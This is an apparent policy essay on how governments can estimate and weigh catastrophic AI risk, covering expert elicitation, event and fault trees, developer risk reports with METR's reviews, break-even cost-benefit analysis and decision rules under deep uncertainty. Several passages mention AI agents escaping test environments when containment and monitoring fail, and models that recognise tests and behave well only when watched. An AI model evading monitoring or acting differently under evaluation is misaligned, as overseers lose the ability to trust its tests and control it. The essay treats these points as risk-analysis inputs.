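The comparison with a pandemic is weaker than it looks because the two likelihoods describe events of very different severity. Australia's 10–20% falls within the British range of 5–25%, but it is the chance of any loss of control that kills ten people or costs a little over A$20 million, while the British figure is the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The Australian threshold is low even by the British register's standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" British cyberattack as one that costs hundreds of millions of pounds, and A$20 million is only about £10 million. Australia's smaller population justifies some of this difference, but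 hardly all of it.

The time windows differ too. Britain scores malicious risks, including deliberate misuse, over two years. If the annual risk is constant, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two. That gets a likelihood score of 4 in Britain, whereas 40–50% would get the highest score. If the risk is rising, the chance in the first two years is lower.

The low threshold alone can't explain the experts' concern, because they expected damage far above the minimum if dangerous capabilities spread.

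A range such as 40–50% can also suggest more agreement than there was. The average is 45% if all 64 experts answer 45%, but also if half answer 5% and the other half 85%. In the second case, a minister should find out what the experts disagree about before relying on the average. The organisers' article doesn't report how widely the answers varied.

The article doesn't explain how the organisers chose the experts. People who find AI threats far-fetched are less likely to give up their time to assess five of them, so a panel of volunteers will probably lean towards concern. The organisers also had a position on AI policy. Their article recommends an Australian AI safety institute and binding rules for developers, and the charity Good Ancestors used the results in *Horizon 2*, its submission to the Department of Home Affairs. These possible biases are reasons to repeat the exercise rather than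 dismiss it. The organisers made their method, definitions and scenarios available to regulators and security agencies, so a body with no stake in the answer could run it again with a panel chosen by published criteria.

The test's main limitation for lawmakers is that nobody estimated how far a new law would reduce the danger. An expert can rate current measures inadequate and also believe that the Australian government has little power over a model trained in California. The 78–93% figure is good evidence that specialists are dissatisfied with current measures. To provide evidence for a particular rule, the organisers would have had to ask each expert for the probability of disaster with and without it.

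### Building an estimate from parts

Most people can't confidently say how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is, but they may do better with narrower questions, such as how often the police catch a group that is trying to make a weapon. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as laying out the steps that lead from a source of danger to harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of what happens along the way. They criticise most published work on AI for doing only one of the two.

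An *event tree* starts with one event and branches at each later step. Each branch has a probability that assumes the earlier steps on its path have happened, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the chance of reaching its end.

This example uses made-up numbers for the imaginary rule that developers must test whether their models can help with biological weapons. Each year, there is a 20% chance that a group tries to start an epidemic. If one does, there is a 50% chance that a model helps it despite the model's safeguards. The group has a 10% chance of producing a working pathogen with that help and a 2% chance without it. If it produces one, it has a 50% chance of releasing the pathogen before anyone stops it, and a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. The rule would cut the chance that a model helps from 50% to 25%.

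| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model helps the group | 50% | 25% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic with AI help | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic without AI help | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Total annual chance | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The rule halves the risk on the first branch, but the total falls by only a third because some of the groups that lose the model's help continue without it. An analyst who drew only the AI branch would overstate the rule's benefit. The tree also gives a probability with the rule and one without it, which the Stress Test did not. Officials need both before they can weigh the rule's cost.

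A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, starting with the disaster and identifying which failures would have to occur together to cause it and which would be enough alone. For example, an AI agent can escape from a test environment unnoticed only if both the containment and the monitoring fail. If each fails once in 100 tests and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 tests. But if half of the flaws that break the containment also disable the monitoring, both fail once in 200 tests, 50 times as often. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

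The numbers in a real tree come from different sources. Developers mostly publish measurements of what a model can do, which Touzet and colleagues treat as inputs to a risk model. A high score on a biology test doesn't measure how many people want to start an epidemic or how many of them the police would catch. Trials with people come closer to estimating one branch of the tree. *Dark Speculation* recounts a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and using a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. The exercise covered only planning, with the models of the time. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had seen "concerning results" in trials of whether models help people make such weapons, and had blocked possible attempts at misuse (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic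 Versus Anthropic*). Amodei was defending the company's safety record, but his statement is still a reason not to assume the 2024 result holds for later models.

When nobody can test a step, analysts use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting probability and severity estimates from specialists. Touzet and colleagues want organisers to check the experts' calibration first by asking questions whose answers the organisers already know. For instance, things an expert calls 10% likely should turn out to be true about a tenth of the time. Organisers can then give more weight to the experts who do well. This catches habitual overconfidence, though a good record on questions with known answers may not carry over to unprecedented events. A tree also lets the analyst match each question to a specialist in that subject. An epidemiologist can estimate how a pathogen would spread without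 having an opinion about AI.

Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain. If each of five estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could in the worst case be wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the equivalent margin is a factor of about 12. Analysts can estimate the spread of the product with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a value from each estimate's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. A spread from one in 500 to one in 50,000 is still useful if the rule is worthwhile throughout that range. If it isn't, officials may have to choose without relying on a probability.

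Safety-critical industries combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that rule out certain events, as Touzet and colleagues found in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. AI developers can't offer comparable guarantees for today's models, because training produces a model's inner workings and nobody designs them part by part.

### Writers and underwriters

A tree covers only the paths that its author thought of. *Dark Speculation* sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes using two separate teams to keep moving events out of the last group. Writers describe disasters in detail, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the teams start again.

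The mathematics comes from insurance. Total harm over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters in the period and each Z is the harm from one of them. In the simplest version, average harm is the rate of disasters multiplied by the length of the period and the average harm per disaster. A disaster that happens once in 500 years and kills 100,000 people causes 200 deaths a year on average. But about 98 decades in 100 would pass without one, and an analyst who counted only past events would report a risk of zero after every one of them.

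Keeping the teams apart matters because people tend to believe their own stories. Readers, too, often find a story more convincing as it becomes more specific, although each added detail makes it less probable. The underwriters still need the detail to check whether each step would work and who might interrupt it. Some scenarios look less worrying after these checks, and the proposal aims to temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

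American terrorism insurance law provides a precedent. Under it, the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario is a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT scattering 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind blowing in a specified direction. Each insurer works out what it would owe for damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers.

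This precedent supports only half of the proposal. Insurers can estimate the *loss* if the bomb goes off because they know which buildings they insure. The scenario's instructions don't require them to estimate how likely the bomb is, which for AI is usually harder. A bomb at that exact place and time is also extremely unlikely, so an underwriter has to treat each scenario as representing a class of similar events, and her estimate depends on how broadly she defines that class. An underwriter who sells a policy too cheaply loses money, which gives her a reason to be accurate that she lacks when she is only filling in a government form.

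The method is still better than leaving the estimate out of an impact assessment, since it produces a written scenario and a number that other people can dispute. It should probably begin with dangers that already have some evidence behind them, such as the escapes of AI agents during testing in 2026. A writer could take one of those incidents and ask what would have happened if the agents had entered a hospital's network.

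### What developers and outside reviewers add

All these methods need recent facts about what models can do, and developers hold most of those facts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of *misalignment* (a model's pursuit of aims that its developer didn't intend) on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and another is that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could undermine several claims together, because a model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them.

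Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

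That last doubt makes the company's finding much weaker evidence. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer's method gives a "low risk" result for 95% of safe models. If it also gives that result for only 5% of dangerous models, a "low risk" result lowers the official's estimate to about 0.6%. If it does so for 80% of dangerous models, the estimate falls only to about 8.6%.

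Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, including the criticism, but under such terms the public might never see a harsher review.

How long METR's finding of low risk holds depends on the reason for it. Good safeguards might also protect the public from next year's model, but limited capability offers no protection once a more capable model arrives. The review's subject was already three months old when the review appeared. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November and considered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been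 low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a finding that would once have stayed valid for six months would be out of date in about three. METR had much wider access for this assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Officials who want to use the estimate therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

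Other METR work shows how to date such a finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that it covers 16 February to 16 March. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours repeated assessments of a whole company over a single assessment when a model goes on sale. An assessment at release comes too late for any harm the model causes while its developer is using it internally.

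Cotra (2026), a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead. An official who copies "low" from a developer's report into a national risk assessment should therefore record it as they would a finding of "no gap", with the date, the models it covers and the missing ability that made the risk low.

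## Weighing the cost of a rule against a small chance of disaster

Officials who know only roughly how likely a disaster is can still judge a rule by working backwards from its cost. *Break-even analysis* calculates how much a rule must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs, and officials then judge whether the rule could plausibly reduce the risk that much. The US Department of Homeland Security has used the method for rules against terrorism. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, which American agencies now follow again, recommends it where important benefits have no price.

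### The calculation

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of *L* dollars. Its yearly probability is *p*₀ without a rule and *p*₁ with it, so the rule lowers the expected yearly loss from *p*₀*L* to *p*₁*L*. If the rule costs *C* a year, it pays for itself when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ≥ *C*, which is the same as *p*₀ − *p*₁ ≥ *C* / *L*

A hypothetical rule costs $500 million a year and guards against a disaster that would kill one million people. If the government values each life at $10 million, *L* is $10 trillion, and the rule must cut the yearly probability of disaster by at least 1 in 20,000 to justify its cost. If the starting risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, that is a 5% reduction. Without the rule, there are 1,000 expected deaths a year, so a 5% reduction saves an expected 50 lives a year at $10 million each.

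Now suppose the disaster would kill 10,000 people. *L* falls to $100 billion and the required cut rises to 1 in 200, which is five times the whole starting risk. Even a rule that eliminated the risk would bring only $100 million a year in benefits from preventing this harm. To cover its cost, it would need another $400 million a year from other benefits, such as a reduction in fraud.

Officials can also run the calculation in reverse when they have an estimate of the risk but not of the loss. The imaginary testing rule for biological weapons cost ten developers a total of $50 million a year, and in the invented event tree it cut the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.12% to 0.08%. Dividing $50 million by that reduction of 0.0004 gives $125 billion, which is how large the loss from an epidemic must be for the rule to break even. At $10 million per life, that is equivalent to 12,500 deaths,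 compared with the more than one million Americans killed by Covid-19.

### Putting a value on the lives

The $10 million in these examples is a value of a statistical life, which agencies can estimate from wages. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 less pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they give up $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on such wage studies, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay.

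The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Across that range, the rule that guards against a million deaths would have to remove between 3% and 7% of the risk to justify its cost. That difference is modest compared with the disagreement over how likely an AI disaster is.

Whose deaths the government counts can matter more. If the million deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 40,000 would be American. A US agency that counted only those would put *L* at $400 billion and find that the rule had to cut the risk by 1 in 800, again more than the whole starting risk. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them but worthwhile for all together.

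The EPA now refuses to put a monetary value on lives. An agency with that policy cannot calculate *L* for a disaster that mainly kills people, but it could still publish the cost per expected death prevented, which would at least let a minister compare the rule with others.

### A package of precautions

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should spend up to $400 billion over ten years on protection against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would then be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying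 in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount the benefit at 7% a year, as if the government paid the whole cost at the start and got nothing back for ten years. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Their best guess is that the risk would fall by 0.5 points. With that figure, the higher value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

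On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total. Whether it would do that is a matter of judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it.

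AI also accounts for very little of the package. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, AI safety research and governance might take up to $10 billion, and nearly all the rest goes on biological threats. On the same assumptions, $10 billion for AI would break even if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000, which looks easy. But that money would pay for research and policy work. A rule that binds developers also imposes costs on companies and their customers, so it needs its own calculation.

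They deliberately leave future generations out. If *L* included everyone who might ever live, it would be so large that *C*/*L* would be practically zero, and a government could justify ruinous taxes for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction. Voters would not put up with that for long. About 80% of the years of American life that the package saves would go to people who are already alive, so it passes the test even if no one else is counted.

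### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) argues that a person whose life is valued at $10 million in official calculations should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones also built a fuller model, in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considered, even if future generations counted for nothing.

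In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts that 1% at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. When Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money would not have reduced it. The other two-thirds must therefore have averaged about 12%. A government that spent 8% would spend too much or too little in most of the simulations, so it has good reason to pay first for research into which assumptions are right.

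The death of every American would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, or about a hundred times US GDP. Spending 1% of GDP for a year would break even if it cut the chance of that loss by about 1 in 10,600.

A loss of a hundred times GDP is reason to question whether the method still works at this scale. Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. People may pay less to avoid each unit of risk when the total cost is a large part of their income. Shulman and Thornley point out a reason the value might instead be higher. The EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die, and the same could apply to an engineered plague.

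Jones supports his figures with the example of Covid-19. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP at the height of the pandemic to slow a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The example shows that a country will pay a lot to avoid deaths, but it doesn't confirm the $10 million figure. At today's output of $86,000 per person, 4% is about $3,400. If public health measures had removed the whole 0.3% risk, Americans would have paid only $1.1 million per expected death prevented. If the measures removed a tenth of the risk, the amount is about $11 million.

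### From software failures to extinction

Jackson and Frelinger (2025) cover a wider range of harms, from industrial accidents to extinction, in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, published with RAND, an American research organisation. They ask what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the disaster. The table applies the invented $500 million rule to four losses. The smallest is a real loss from 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. It cost American firms more than $5 billion, according to a 2026 RAND paper.

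| Disaster | Loss | Cut in yearly risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Software failure on the scale of CrowdStrike's | $5 billion | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 1 in 200 |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Death of everyone in the United States | $3.3 quadrillion | 1 in 6.6 million |

The rule would have to prevent about one software failure every ten years to justify its cost on those failures alone, and officials could check that against accident records. But nobody could ever observe a 1 in 6.6 million reduction in the chance of a disaster. The calculation is therefore easiest to satisfy where the evidence is weakest, and an advocate can make a rule pass simply by assuming a larger disaster.

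One defence is to repeat the calculation under many different assumptions. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* does this for public research. According to a summary by Society Speaks (2026), an online discussion site, the study uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

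A hypothetical research programme shows why the range matters. Suppose it costs $10 billion a year and guards against a loss of $10 trillion. To break even, it must cut the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a tenth of a 1% starting risk but all of a 0.1% starting risk. If the research also makes ordinary AI products reliable enough to bring $6 billion a year in extra benefits, preventing disaster needs to be worth only $4 billion a year, and the required cut falls by 60%. An official who sees these results together can tell that the decision depends mainly on the starting risk and the everyday benefits.

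### Probabilities that nobody can check

Critics object that a starting risk such as 1 in 1,000 is made up. Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem, because its threshold, the rule's cost divided by the loss from a disaster (*C*/*L*), doesn't contain a probability. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government make insurers price severe AI disasters, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The insurers' estimates would supply *L*.

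Deciding whether a rule can meet the threshold still requires estimating the probability of disaster. A rule cannot remove more risk than exists, so the $500 million rule cannot meet the threshold if the chance of a million deaths is below 1 in 20,000 a year. If the rule can remove at most 5% of the risk, that chance has to be at least 1 in 1,000 a year.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This is a good answer when the rule would still be worth its cost at a tenth of the estimated risk. They concede that their AI figures are the most speculative of the three. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. But in an earlier survey, researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in wording.

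The evidence is firmer for pandemics, because the world has had them. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. This argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. An AI rule can occasionally use the same argument, if it would also reduce a harm with a long record, such as fraud or software failure. If reducing those harms is enough to justify the rule's cost, officials can leave the disputed probability of disaster out of the calculation.

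### Rules that may not work

Jones's simulations include cases in which no amount of spending would help, a possibility most advocates of a new rule leave out. In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts expressed limited optimism about most of the measures and grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. However, they were judging whether the measures were feasible and desirable, and a measure that Congress is unlikely to pass might still work well if passed.

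A rule can also increase the danger, for example by driving development to a less careful company or country. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the $500 million rule removes 10% of the risk, and a 40% chance that it adds 5%. On average it removes 4%, which is less than the 5% it needs, even though it will probably remove 10%.

When a rule is meant to prevent an unlikely disaster, it is best to choose one whose effects people can see early. Officials can count how many models failed a mandatory test and check whether developers then fixed them. These figures don't measure the risk of an epidemic, but a rule that never changes what any developer does is not reducing that risk. If the rule has changed nothing after two or three years, the government can repeal it and will have lost only what it cost until then.

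### What delay costs

Opponents of strict rules argue that the largest cost is the good that AI would have done in the meantime. *C* should include that loss, but counting everything AI is worth would overstate it. If a test holds back a new model for a week, customers still have the old one and lose only a week of the improvement. Suppose the new model is worth $50 billion a year more to the public than the old one. A week's delay then costs about $1 billion, which roughly triples the yearly cost of the $500 million rule. To justify that cost, the rule has to remove about 15% of the risk of a million deaths instead of 5%.

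The objection is stronger when AI saves lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for rapid growth. People with fairly strong risk aversion would accept about 2% or less, because more income adds little to an already comfortable life. But if AI also halved the death rate, such as by curing cancer, the same people would accept a risk of about 25%. They have little reason to care whether cancer or AI kills them, so they would consider their total risk of death.

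This is a strong argument against giving up advanced AI, but a much weaker one against a testing rule, which only delays the cures by weeks.

Some safety measures need not delay new AI models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among research on new capabilities, safety research and service to customers. The company can do more safety research by taking computing power from customers, who then get less service now but receive new capabilities on the same date. When Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a rule that takes computing power from customers early on lowers the chance to 51%. When he assumes 25%, the rule lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows capability research. Because the starting probabilities are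 assumptions, the results are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Slowing research may also cause a country to lose its lead over a rival. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could do so and stay ahead, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack assumes that slowing research would have safety benefits and that companies would go on deploying AI in the meantime. The argument therefore addresses only the drawbacks of slowing research, which would be greater under a rule that also restricted deployment.

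### Cheaper ways to save lives

At $10 million per life, a rule can pass the test and still be a poor way to save people. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best charities can save a life in poor countries for roughly $5,000. At that price, the $500 million the rule costs each year would save 100,000 people, while a rule that just breaks even saves 50 on average.

The comparison is uncomfortable but fair for anyone deciding where to give money. It is less useful to a regulator, because if a government drops an AI rule, the developers keep the $500 million and none of it goes to malaria nets. The comparison also depends on whose lives are counted. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life it is expected to save. If foreigners count equally, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people saves five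 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life.

Regulators should take the objection more seriously when another measure would reduce the same danger at lower cost. A rule on developers makes a disaster less likely, but a government can also reduce the losses if one occurs. The 2026 RAND paper recommends that companies limit what their AI agents may do, for example by capping how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and that power and water systems keep ways of running without AI. It adds that resilience would almost certainly be critical early in a pandemic caused by AI-assisted terrorism.

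A measure that reduces the loss breaks even when *p*₀ multiplied by the reduction is at least *C*. With a starting risk of 1 in 1,000, a $500 million programme of emergency vaccines must cut the expected loss from an epidemic by $500 billion, which means saving 50,000 of the million people who would otherwise die. The required reduction is again 5%, so the calculation doesn't favour either approach in advance. But vaccines also work against natural epidemics, and they still help if the dangerous model came from a country the rule doesn't cover.

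### Allowing for dislike of risk

All these calculations treat a 1% chance of losing $1 million as being as bad as a certain loss of $10,000. Economists call this *risk neutrality*. Most people are risk-averse and buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

The revoked 2023 edition of Circular A-4 let agencies account for risk aversion by replacing an uncertain outcome with its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that people would consider just as good. Under the 2003 edition, now back in force, agencies should generally assume risk neutrality and explain any other choice. An agency can still include risk aversion for an AI catastrophe, but it has to make the case itself.

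The reasoning is that a dollar matters more to people who have less. For comparing gains to rich and poor people, the 2023 edition suggested treating the value of an extra dollar as inversely proportional to income raised to the power of 1.4. On that scale, a dollar is worth about 2.6 times as much to someone whose income has halved.

The same scale can show how risk aversion affects the weight given to a small chance of disaster. A person who earns $80,000 and faces a 1% chance of losing half of it has an average loss of $400, but she would pay about $635 to avoid the risk. If she faces a 1% chance of losing 99% of her income instead, the average loss is $792 and she would pay about $9,700. The adjustment hardly matters for ordinary rules, because a cost of $500 million spread across the country is about $1.50 a person.

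The adjustment suits lost income better than lost lives. Using the value of a statistical life, a million deaths in one epidemic count the same as a million deaths in separate accidents. The epidemic may well be worse, because it could also overwhelm hospitals and stop food deliveries. An analyst who thinks so should add those losses to *L*, where readers can see and dispute them.

### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

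The person who might lose 99% of her income would pay 12 times the average loss, and that multiple keeps growing as the possible loss approaches everything she has. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out what this implies in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

His argument has two parts. The first concerns *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Even if the possible outcomes follow an ordinary bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is. With few past cases to learn from, an analyst has to allow for much wider curves too, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under a single best guess of the width.

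The second part is risk aversion. Let *c* be what people have left to consume after the disaster, and *η* the power that sets how quickly a dollar gains value as they get poorer (1.4 in the example). To find what a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is worth, the analyst multiplies the probability of each *c* by *c*^(−*η*) and adds up the results. As *c* approaches zero, *c*^(−*η*) grows without limit. If the tail is so fat that the probability doesn't shrink fast enough to offset this growth, the total is infinite. Society should then give up almost anything today for a little more security. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

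Weitzman concluded that cost-benefit results for climate policy are much less reliable than they look. He didn't recommend unlimited spending. An analyst can avoid an infinite expected loss by assuming a limit on how bad things can get, but the answer then depends on that limit, and hardly anyone knows where to set it.

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). The theorem holds only if tails are fat enough and people are risk-averse enough, and he saw no convincing evidence that climate change meets those conditions. He also found the assumption about risk aversion implausible because it implies that people would pay any amount to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, and societies don't behave that way about asteroids. Finally, a climate catastrophe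 requires several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence worsens.

Nordhaus's objection to unlimited risk aversion applies fully to AI. If any chance of catastrophe were intolerable, a government could neither permit advanced AI nor forbid it, because without AI the world might fail to stop some other catastrophe. His point about responding in time is much weaker for AI. Governments can watch AI-assisted fraud grow and react, but a model that escapes human control might leave them no time. Nobody has observed enough AI disasters to know how likely the most extreme ones are.

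Rare, very large disasters can account for most of the expected deaths even if no possible death toll is infinite. In an invented example where a disaster ten times as large is one-fifth as likely, the larger disaster adds twice as many expected deaths as the smaller one.

| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 | 30 |
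| 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 | 70 |
| 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | 80 | 150 |
| 10 million | 1 in 62,500 | 160 | 310 |
| 100 million | 1 in 312,500 | 320 | 630 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1.6 million | 640 | 1,270 |

Suppose the $500 million rule removes 5% of the risk in every row, and each life is valued at $10 million wherever the person lives. An analyst who stops at 100 million deaths finds benefits of $315 million a year and rejects the rule. Including the last row raises the benefits to $635 million, and the analyst recommends it. The decision depends entirely on a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1.6 million, which no expert could distinguish from a chance ten times smaller. A minister might still adopt the rule, but the assessment should give the result both with and without that row.

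## Deciding when no probability can be defended

Break-even analysis works only if officials can say whether a risk is above or below some threshold, and for some AI disasters they can't. One specialist may put the chance of losing control of a model at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100,000, with no record of past cases to show who is closer. This is *deep uncertainty*, where nobody can assign a probability with reasonable confidence. Analysts can still compare policies, but not by multiplying a loss by its probability.

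### Keeping the danger in the assessment

American agencies get little guidance on cases where no probability can be defended. Under Circular A-4, they should describe several plausible scenarios and consider more research. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) objects that the circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or use them.

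Without guidance, an agency may leave the danger out of its analysis. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2011) gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

He proposes new instructions, adapted from the rules for environmental impact statements because agencies and courts already know them. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) prints the text. An agency would have to state that it can't quantify the likelihood of an outcome, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the outcome using generally accepted methods. It would have to include unlikely catastrophes if credible evidence supports the analysis and the analysis doesn't rest on "pure conjecture".

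Under these instructions, an agency studying the hypothetical testing rule could not omit an AI-assisted epidemic just because it had no estimate of the probability. The evidence requirement would exclude disasters that are only imagined. It might also exclude dangers from models more capable than any yet tested, unless reviewers accept a trend in test results as evidence.

### Three decision rules

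Suppose officials are choosing between no new rule, a duty to report incidents, and a licence that developers need before release. The table shows how much each policy would benefit the public, in billions of dollars, in three scenarios. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Benign (95%) | Serious (4%) | Disastrous (1%) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
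| No rule | 100 | 0 | −300 | **92** | −300 | 150 |
| Incident reporting | 90 | 20 | −200 | 84.3 | −200 | **50** |
| Licensing | 0 | 10 | −150 | −1.1 | **−150** | 100 |

An official who wants the *highest expected value* multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. She chooses no rule.

An official who wants the best worst case ignores the probabilities and compares only each option's lowest payoff. He chooses licensing, because it loses at most 150. Economists call this the maximin rule.

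A policy's *regret* in a scenario is how far its payoff falls short of the best one available. If disaster strikes, having no rule loses 300 and licensing, the best policy in that case, loses 150, so the regret from having no rule is 150. An official who wants to minimize the maximum regret chooses reporting, whose regret is never more than 50.

These officials agree on every payoff but disagree about how much weight to give the disaster, so another study of what licensing costs would not settle their argument. If the chance of the serious scenario stays at 4%, reporting has a higher expected value than no rule once the chance of disaster exceeds 8%, and licensing has a higher expected value than reporting only above 62%. Two experts who put the chance of disaster at 1% and 5% would therefore both choose no rule, while two who put it at 5% and 15% would choose different policies. Anyone who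 supports licensing on these figures must either think disaster is more likely than not or give the worst case far more weight than its probability justifies.

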